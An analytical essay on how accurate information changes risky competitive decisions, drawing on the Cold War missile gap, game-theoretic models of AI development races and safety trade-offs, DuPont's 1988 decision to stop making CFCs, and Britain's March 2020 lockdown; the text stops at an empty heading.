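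The intelligence agencies agreed that a gap was coming but not on its size. An essay by the CIA (1975) traces their dispute over the pace of the Soviet programme to two estimates of late 1959. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each side forecast in 1960 for the number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
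| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

On 21 September 1961 the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate, to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's historical series includes the estimate as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Ellsberg's memoir says that a 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. On either figure, even the Army and Navy had forecast at least twice as many missiles as the Soviets had, and the Air Force at least eight times as many.

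In a 1968 talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA admitted that the US intelligence community had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and hadn't found the error until 1961. The paper attributes the panic mainly to the run of Soviet successes in space and to public comparisons between what the Soviets might build and what the Americans planned to. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, and they estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately. They judged shorter-range missiles rather poorly, though, so their ICBM estimates don't show that their methods were better in general.

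Another CIA publication, *What was the Missile Gap?*, credits aerial and satellite photography with a more accurate count that let policy makers "shift gears". But the buildup did not slow, and by 1965 the United States had gone from about 40 ICBMs to more than 1,000, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Kennedy had used the missile gap against the Republicans, and it is still unclear how much he believed in it. If he mostly wanted a larger force, or to look tough, a better estimate in 1959 would have made less difference than the size of the error suggests.

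On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech that let the Soviets know Washington had seen through their bluff. Seven months later Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage Gilpatric had exposed. The speech may have contributed to that decision, in which case the true figures alarmed the Soviets even though they should have calmed the Americans.

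### The lesson for AI

Belfield and Ruhl tell both stories in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). They write that some of the most brilliant people of a generation twice thought they were in a race, sprinted when they didn't need to, and regretted it. The bomb and the ICBM arrived sooner than they otherwise would have, and an American president now has only minutes to decide how to answer a warning of attack. They argue that governments should therefore gather intelligence vigorously and judge it soberly before joining a race. Such mistakes may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder for outsiders to verify than missiles. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an AI advance fairly easily and that rivals might then spend heavily trying to match it.

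They also concede that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942 given what they knew, which is the main objection to their own argument. A decision can be reasonable and still rest on a false belief, and a government that waits for certainty about a rival's secret programme may wait too long. This objection is strong for 1942, when the fear was plausible and losing would have been terrible. It is less convincing for 1944, when nobody had set a point for reviewing whether the project was still justified, or for 1960, when the armed services were giving the president forecasts that differed by a factor of four.

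In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl doubted claims of an "AI gap" with China because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea of a race for almost the opposite reason, that leads in AI don't last. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. If knowledge leaks this fast, a country that speeds up also speeds up its rival. Arbel and Tokson add that there is no finish line, and that talk of a race can create one, since each side takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent.

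Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions, such as the decades-long leads that a few countries and companies have held in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips. An AI system that could improve itself might also give its owner a lasting advantage, although they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up.

The historical lesson is harder to apply if AI rivals are only months apart. American leaders who learned the truth about the German bomb in 1944 and Soviet missiles in 1961 found that the United States was far ahead. Leaders who ask for an accurate picture of the AI industry may instead learn that their competitor is close behind.

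### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how dangerous an AI race becomes when the competitors know more about one another. It assumes that the first advanced AI would be so powerful that finishing first matters greatly.

Each team in their model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

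A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

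Take two teams that know both capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from overtaking is then just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or more simply *s* > *d*/*e*.

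So the leader can raise its safety only as far as *d*/*e* without losing the race. Its safety level is the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that level.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 at that lower enmity, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the other team gains nothing by overtaking.

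The leader would much rather be careful, but it accepts an 80% risk of disaster because being any more careful would let the team behind it win, and that team would take even more risk. If its lead is as large as the enmity between the teams, the leader can be completely safe. This fits the two historical races, in which the United States was so far ahead that it had no need to hurry, and would have realized this if it had known how far behind its rivals were.

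### What the teams would do in ignorance

Now suppose that neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *t*, its chance of winning goes up by *t*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the team gains *t* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it also adds *t* to the risk of disaster in the half of all cases in which it would have won anyway, at a cost of *t*/2. The gain and the cost balance at

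*s* = *μ*/(2*e*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 1 and there is no risk at all.

If the same two teams know both capabilities, everything depends on the lead. In a quarter of such races the lead is greater than 1, and the leader can afford complete safety. In the rest, the risk averages 56%. Over all races it is

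∫₀¹ (1 − *d*) × (2 − *d*)/2 d*d* = 5/12,

or about 42%. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same figure. They call the effect an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm.

The zero is less robust than it looks, because *μ* = 2 is the smallest range of capabilities at which two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 are completely safe. The formulas give these risks for other ranges, and for teams that know only their own capability:

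| Capabilities | Enmity | Nobody knows any | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but no government can make AI companies ignorant of their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers were close to total ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A regulator today would choose between the last two columns, by requiring companies to publish what their systems can do or letting them keep it secret. Publication leads to more risk than secrecy does in three rows, the same risk in one, and less when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1.

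Adding competitors can raise the risk more than giving teams better information. With five teams, capabilities from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is already 60% when no team has any information, and information raises it only to 67%. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and building trust between teams.

### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

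In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by only a millionth of a point. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a blog post that analyses the model, calls this a "cliff". When two teams are level, a tiny cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. That gain always outweighs the small loss of safety, so the teams keep undercutting each other until no safety remains.

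Without the cliff, a team has to weigh the percentage by which a cut in safety reduces its chance of a safe result against the percentage by which it raises its chance of winning. If the rival is equally careful and its success would be worth half as much as the team's own, a 1% reduction in the chance of a safe result is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2%. The required gain is larger if the rival is more careful and smaller if the rival is reckless. A team that wrongly believes its rival is reckless can therefore become reckless too, even if it is right about the rival's progress.

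Emery-Xu and colleagues put chance into the race itself. Their two competitors are states, and the probability that the first one wins is

1/(1 + e^(−*m* × *g*)),

where *g* is how far its score is ahead and e ≈ 2.718 is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity. The number *m* measures what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0 every race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, small leads count for more, and in the limit the leader always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed.

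If two equally capable states with an enmity of 1 are both completely safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. In the original model, a state that then cuts its safety to 0.99 is certain to win, which raises its expected payoff to 0.99. At *m* = 2, cutting safety to 0.8 raises the chance of winning only to 60% and lowers the expected payoff to 0.48, so both states stay safe. At *m* = 6, the same cut raises the chance of winning to 77% and the expected payoff to 0.61. When *m* is above 2, the equilibrium safety level for these two states is 2/*m*, where the gain from a small further cut equals the loss. At *m* = 6, the risk of disaster is therefore 67%.

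Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises with decisiveness in most settings, and that publishing capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with high enmity, secrecy becomes safer at about *m* = 6. Teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, are at least as safe as teams that know only their own. These findings support part of the earlier result, but not the part that would justify secrecy in most races.

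The evidence from real races is thinner. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish their results and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts for close rivals. That counts against the extreme version of the model, in which safety vanishes, but we can't observe how much the same laboratories would have invested with no rivals. Among the historical examples, the space race fits well. Eisenhower had given satellites low priority until Sputnik showed how far the Soviets had got, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The missile build-up fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain it by American ignorance, which is plausible up to 1961. But the Americans built most of their missiles after that, when they knew they were far ahead, which in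 the model is a reason to relax.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures, because developers become more certain what extra effort will achieve. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads erode and second place is still valuable, losing matters little and publication does little harm. If the first company to automate its own research could stay ahead permanently, a small lead would matter a great deal, and the original model would be closer to the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

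### The rival's position and the shared danger

The information in these models is about capability, or who is ahead, while warnings about AI catastrophe are about harm to everyone. We can test this difference in the model by Armstrong and colleagues by making a disaster worth −*D* to both teams instead of 0. The same comparison as before then gives the leader's safety as the smaller of 1 and *d* × (1 + *D*)/*e*, so a worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity.

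If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2 learn that a disaster would be worse than they thought, the risk falls from 80% to 60% when *D* = 1, and to zero when *D* = 4. Accurate information makes this race safer when it is about the danger, but more dangerous when it is about a close rival.

It also matters who believes the news. The leader's precautions depend on how tempted the other team is to overtake it, not on the leader's own fear of disaster. If only the leader learns how bad a disaster would be, nothing changes, because the team behind is still willing to cut corners. The leader can take more precautions even if only the team behind learns this, as long as the leader can see that it has. An effort to inform the best-known company or the strongest government could therefore succeed completely without reducing the risk.

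All this assumes that a team's own precautions affect the chance of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much darker conclusion, that players will race however large the catastrophe is, because winners and losers suffer it alike and it cancels out of their comparison. A simple version shows how. Let the AI cause a disaster with probability *q*, whoever builds it. A team that builds it first can expect (1 − *q*) − *q* × *D*. If its rival does so, the team can expect (1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*) − *q* × *D*. The difference is

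(1 − *q*) × *e*,

which doesn't contain *D* at all. A team that is sure somebody will build the AI, and that nobody can make it safer, has no reason to hold back even if it knows exactly how terrible the result could be. This is the situation of the developer that expects its rival to cause the same loss anyway.

The two results differ in what the teams believe about their own influence, so information about that influence may be more useful than information about the size of the danger. Evidence that a particular precaution halves the risk, or that a rival will pause if others do, would give a team a reason to act that a larger estimate of *D* wouldn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a flat-out race and that both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety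 research advances almost as fast as AI can, and under some conditions it is the only equilibrium. Both firms in this model understand the danger, but neither has a reason to expect the other to slow down.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, describes the same problem inside a single developer. Risk evaluation can reveal that a company's systems are about to exceed what it can safely handle, but competition makes it harder for the company to hold back as it must. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They would be making the same calculation as Groves in 1944, except that the project itself could cause the disaster they were weighing.

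A race also encourages secrecy about capabilities, which tends to extend to evidence of danger. Governments could try to separate the two, for example by having developers share the results of safety tests but not the methods behind their systems. The separation would be imperfect, because a report that a new model can help design a weapon would alert everyone to the danger but also show competitors that such a model is possible, much as the release of o1 showed them that reasoning models worked.

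## The ozone layer and DuPont's reversal, 1985 to 1988

Competing companies have sometimes acted on evidence of a shared danger. In March 1988 the American company DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them. Its chairman had refused to do so less than three weeks earlier. Nine days before the announcement, a panel of scientists had reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's costs, products and competitors can hardly have changed in those weeks, so the case is an unusually clear test of whether information changed a decision.

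### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 25 miles up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. CFCs are so stable that they can stay in the air for decades.

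In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that this stability made CFCs dangerous. The molecules eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide (ClO). When this meets a single oxygen atom, the chlorine comes free again:

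Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. CFCs also rise and break down so slowly that the damage would keep growing for some time after production stopped. If a government waited to act until it could measure the ozone loss, the eventual loss would be larger than the one it had measured.

### The campaign for delay

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont and other companies responded by putting $3–5 million into academic research on the theory, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that CFC-related businesses contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

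DuPont also promised in a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975 that, if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". *Du Pont*, a case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, contrasts this promise with a trade magazine's report two weeks later that the company's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale". Greenpeace was hostile to DuPont, but Maxwell and Briscoe also describe an expensive publicity campaign.

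The campaign failed to save the CFC aerosol market. Consumer companies began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal.

Some of the industry's doubts had a scientific basis. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2 and 4%. In a 1981 paper for the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the chemical industry cited calculations that CFCs, carbon dioxide and jet aircraft together would cause no significant change before 2000. But the companies treated uncertainty as a reason to continue, when the forecasts could just as easily have been too low. The forecasts turned out to omit the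 reactions that mattered most in Antarctica.

### A treaty before the proof

In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported a loss that the models had not predicted. By 1984, the spring ozone layer over the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural air movements had caused the loss.

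DuPont first changed its position while the debate was still going on. In June 1986, two of its scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, noticed that growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost aerosol sales. They ran the growing CFC output through models like those in a 1985 international assessment and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, DuPont said it supported a worldwide limit on emissions, though it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels.

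Governments were divided. The United States proposed a 95% cut in December 1986 but retreated to 50% by April 1987, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Papers at the Reagan Library (2024) show that Commerce Department officials doubted a treaty was possible. Europeans were still using CFCs in spray cans, and the officials thought that a second unilateral American cut would achieve no more than the first and might harm American industry. *Stratospheric Ozone Status*, a White House memo from May 1987 (Bledsoe, 1987), listed waiting for more science as one of the options. President Ronald Reagan eventually overruled the opponents of a treaty. Some people think he was influenced by having twice had skin cancer removed.

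On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level in 1989 and halve it by mid-1998. On the same day, a NASA research plane flew into the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide at about 500 times the normal level while ozone fell sharply. Zurer (1988) reports in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* that such measurements ended the argument over what caused the hole. In the extreme cold of Antarctic winter, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into active ones. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone in some layers within weeks.

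The signatories had therefore agreed to halve their consumption before they had this proof. According to Hoffman and Wells in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, the signatories had also set aside preliminary findings of ozone loss outside Antarctica. Maxwell and Briscoe think that fear of a "hole" did more to bring about the treaty than the science did. But governments could also defend the treaty as a hedge, because they had committed to a gradual cut and agreed to review the science at least every four years, so they could tighten the limits if the findings got worse.

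It did get worse. The ozone hole had formed when the atmosphere contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and a UNEP official told Zurer that the treaty would still let this rise to 6 or 7. Halving emissions of a gas that lasts for decades doesn't stop it from accumulating.

### Twenty days in March 1988

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, replied on 4 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that he repeated the promise but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

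The Ozone Trends Panel published its summary on 15 March. Watson, Albritton and colleagues write in the full report's *Introduction* that average ozone fell by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 across a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of the United States and Europe. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0%. Experts at the time thought each percentage point of ozone loss could raise skin cancer rates by 5 to 7%, so a lasting loss of 1.7 to 3.0% could mean about 9 to 21% more skin cancer.

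On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again. He called the report "important new information" and said DuPont would seek "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the compounds, but he gave no date for it.

Heckert's earlier letter, as Greenpeace quotes it, had also said that nobody could measure how much CFCs contributed to any observed change in ozone. The panel hadn't fully answered that objection. It said only that the northern losses might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. It was much more confident that man-made chlorine had caused the Antarctic hole, but scientists had already published strong evidence of that the previous autumn.

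The northern losses were new, though, and they undermined an argument DuPont had relied on. In its 1986 statement, the company had pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. Measurements now showed a persistent change over places where hundreds of millions of people lived. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont's own analysis also suggested that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal agreement, even if governments made the cuts in five years instead of ten.

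### Other reasons to stop

DuPont said that it had based its decision on science alone. One of its managers later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science was the only reason, because DuPont had already worked out in 1986 what a phase-out would mean for its business.

DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year but made little profit on them. The collapse of the American aerosol market had left factories with spare capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, a fifth of the volume would bring in the same revenue, though not necessarily the same profit, because the substitutes cost more to make. They also required difficult chemical engineering, which would keep out smaller competitors. But few customers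 would pay such prices while CFCs were still available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

These advantages help explain why DuPont supported an international limit in 1986. They do less to explain why it reversed its position in March 1988, because a phase-out was as commercially attractive on 4 March as on 24 March. If Heckert had only wanted a respectable occasion to announce one, he could have used the senators' letter.

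European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly found a substitute. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tests whether the industry was hiding a breakthrough. She counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned at least one of 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with those on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not growing. She estimates that the treaty then increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, or by 135% and 180% using a different method of comparison. Companies with a finished invention would probably have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty created a market, but the number of patents rose gradually. Her data cover the whole industry, so they can't rule out that DuPont knew somewhat more than its rivals.

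The effect of the science is harder to separate from the threat of regulation. Congress was already considering a law stricter than the treaty, and DuPont officials realised that the panel's findings would speed up the legal timetable. The report may have changed Heckert's mind about the atmosphere, or only about what governments would do. Either way, the information changed the decision, but when a company responds only to the threat of regulation, evidence will not change its decisions unless a government is likely to believe the evidence and act on it.

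McFarland's role fits the regulatory explanation slightly better. He was the panel's only member from industry, so he probably knew its main results when Heckert sent his refusal. Yet he and Steed waited until the panel had published to recommend ending production. This isn't strong evidence, because McFarland may have had to keep the draft findings confidential until then.

DuPont had refused when it faced public pressure alone, but that pressure may have made a second refusal harder. The senators' letter embarrassed the company. Officials denied that it had influenced them, but when they visited senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter. DuPont had also said publicly in 1975 what sort of evidence would make it stop, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project never did. After 15 March, it would have had to break that promise openly or argue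 that the evidence wasn't good enough. One vice-president also said that if DuPont didn't act, other producers would withdraw first and take the credit.

Other companies read the same report and waited. In May, an Allied-Signal executive who chaired a research panel of 19 CFC producers said that the industry's silence didn't mean it agreed, and that the producers were analysing the raw data themselves. The evidence best explains when DuPont decided. The company's commercial position and its expectations about the law explain why it could decide within days when its competitors did not.

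### Science that opposing governments could accept

Governments had commercial reasons to distrust one another's scientists. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market after the aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling. Europeans could easily have seen a purely American warning as an attempt to impose the same loss on them.

NASA had formed the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 with two other American agencies, UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization. More than 100 scientists from 12 countries took part, including both Rowland and McFarland. They re-analysed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements instead of summarising published papers. They rejected an alarming claim that satellites had detected a global ozone loss of about 1% a year, because part of the satellite instruments had deteriorated in orbit and earlier researchers had corrected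 for this wrongly. This made it difficult to accuse the panel of accepting evidence just because it made CFCs look bad.

Wayne Evans, of Canada's atmospheric environment service, objected that the panel's corrections to old ground measurements could be "fudging". Most scientists at the meeting where he spoke accepted the corrections, and the producers had obtained the raw data, so they could check the corrections themselves. Independent evaluators at AI companies would need similar access for outsiders to trust their findings.

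UNEP brought forward the treaty's first scientific review from 1990 to 1989. It set up panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined their work into a set of options for revising the treaty. Reviewing technology and economics was useful because governments that agreed about the danger could still disagree about whether industry could manage without CFCs. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

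Shared science didn't settle every dispute. Developing countries argued that rich ones had caused the problem, and the revision went through only after rich countries promised a fund to help pay for the change. Some American politicians never accepted the findings. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes a 1995 congressional hearing where opponents of the CFC ban still disputed its scientific basis.

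### Why stopping was affordable

DuPont would never have had to pay for most of the skin cancers its products caused, so, like the developer who bears only part of the loss, it could have believed the evidence and kept selling those products. The company would act on what it knew only if stopping was cheap enough or continuing was expensive enough.

Some cuts in CFC use cost very little. Users could recycle CFCs or waste less of them, and in April 1988 makers of foam food packaging agreed to switch to a compound already on sale that did 95% less damage to ozone. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder, but they made up so little of the price that even a much more expensive substitute would add little to it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made it harder for a rival to move abroad and take customers from a company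 that complied. In an AI race, by contrast, a developer that slows down may lose.

Nobody could be sure in 1988 that a complete phase-out would be cheap. DuPont thought it would need about five years to test substitutes for toxicity and build factories, and warned that sealed buildings might need redesigning to let in fresh air if the substitutes were late. In August, *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported users as saying that no alternative matched CFCs for efficiency and durability. Dugoua argues that the modest first target helped because companies had to begin research to meet it, and this research lowered the expected cost of further cuts. Governments could then agree to a ban that they would have rejected in 1987. Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

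DuPont gained less than it had hoped, because electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to make boards that needed no cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs. But the company had now invested in substitutes, and it treated scientific uncertainty differently. In the 1970s it had used gaps in the evidence to argue for delay. In 1991 its executives took the latest ozone measurements to the head of the EPA and urged him to bring the ban forward.

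## The British lockdown decision, March 2020

In March 2020 the British government had only weeks to respond to a new virus, whereas DuPont had fourteen years to consider the theory that CFCs destroyed ozone. Scientists were still revising their estimates of how fast the virus spread. On 5 March the government's advisers saw no scientific grounds for giving up containment, the effort to find each case and isolate the person's contacts. On 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered people to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that governments had no choice by then, but only because of what they had failed to do earlier.

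### Doubling times and hospital beds

An epidemic's doubling time is the number of days infections take to double. Over 15 days, infections grow 8-fold if they double every five days, and 32-fold if they double every three.

On 18 March the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, applied this arithmetic to London's hospitals in a paper for Johnson, which a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) quotes. London had 800 intensive care beds, and patients already occupied more than 100 of them. If numbers doubled every five to six days and existing measures had no effect, the beds would be full in 15 days. Other doubling times give very different deadlines:

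| Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 15 days | Time for 100 patients to become 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0-fold | 32-fold | 9 days |
| 4 days | 3.4-fold | 13-fold | 12 days |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 8-fold | 15 days |
| 7 days | 2.0-fold | 4.4-fold | 21 days |

New restrictions take two to three weeks to reduce intensive care admissions, because people fall seriously ill some time after they catch the virus. Strict measures on 18 March might just have worked in time if the epidemic was doubling every five days, but if it was doubling every three days, intensive care beds would have filled before any measure could help.

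### What the advisers believed

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together government scientists and outside experts. On 11 February it put the epidemic's doubling time at 4 to 5 days, according to minutes published by the UK government. On 5 March, the minutes of its *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) show, SAGE supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, starting within one to two weeks, and further social isolation about two weeks after that.

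Eight days later the advisers realised their data were old. The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), from 13 March, say figures were reaching the modellers 5 to 7 days late, so there were more cases than SAGE had thought and the country might be further into the epidemic. A week-old count is too low by a factor of 2.6 if infections double every five days, and by a factor of five if they double every three. SAGE still thought the epidemic was on broadly the same path and would peak at about the same time.

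The advisers' estimate of the doubling time then became less accurate. On 18 March they were assuming 5 to 7 days, which was longer than their February figure. But reported cases had risen from 590 on 12 March to 1,950 on 17 March, doubling about every three days. The advisers had some reason to distrust this trend, since case counts depend on who gets tested. Intensive care admissions are harder to miss, and on 20 March SPI-M-O (2020), SAGE's modelling subgroup, estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every 3 to 5 days. It thought London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if new measures began that day. SAGE adopted a figure of 3 to 4 days on 23 March, and the modellers had until 26 March to agree on a doubling time for the epidemic.

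julesandjames (2023), a blog by two climate modellers, uses these dates to dispute the account of Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Vallance recalled that SAGE changed its mind around the weekend of 14–15 March, after a meeting of the modelling subgroup. The bloggers point out that the meeting took place on 20 March and suggest that he confused two weekends. They are right about the doubling time. But the minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) show that by 16 March SAGE had already changed its advice on urgency, and wanted additional social distancing "as soon as possible". The advisers had therefore seen that they needed to hurry a week before they knew how much.

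Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling group at Imperial College London and sat on SAGE, now thinks the doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he partly blames slow estimates on SAGE's practice of waiting until several independent groups had produced comparable results. His group published an estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February, but SAGE's modelling subgroup didn't include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Ferguson is defending his own group's work. Waiting for agreement protects ministers from relying on a single bad model, but an epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

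### Report 9

On 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published *Report 9*, the best-known forecast of the pandemic. They simulated how the virus would spread through households, schools and workplaces in Great Britain and the United States, and compared two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping it, so that hospitals can cope while people become immune. Suppression reduces contact until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so cases fall.

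The model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. The best mitigation policy combined isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. Ferguson and colleagues found that it would roughly halve the deaths, but demand for critical care beds would still peak at eight times the surge capacity. They concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, although governments might have to maintain it until there was a vaccine.

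SAGE changed its advice on the same day, and Johnson asked people to work from home where they could and avoid non-essential contact. Johnson's staff had started to abandon the old plan before Report 9 came out. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a meeting on 14 March at which they worked on a whiteboard, and private notes containing the words "WE ARE NOT READY". Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told the Inquiry that models hadn't played a big part in moving the government towards lockdown. Simmons says in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models* that written evidence from Ben Warner, who advised Downing Street on data, partly supports Cummings.

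Simmons is hostile to the models, and Cummings has his own reputation to protect. But Whitty's forecast for London needed only the number of beds, the number of patients and a doubling time, so officials could have seen the danger without a simulation. Ferguson's group worked for SAGE, so its results could have reached officials before publication. Report 9 probably made the case for suppression harder to resist, and it gave the public a reason for the change, but there is little evidence that it started the change.

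### What the model left out

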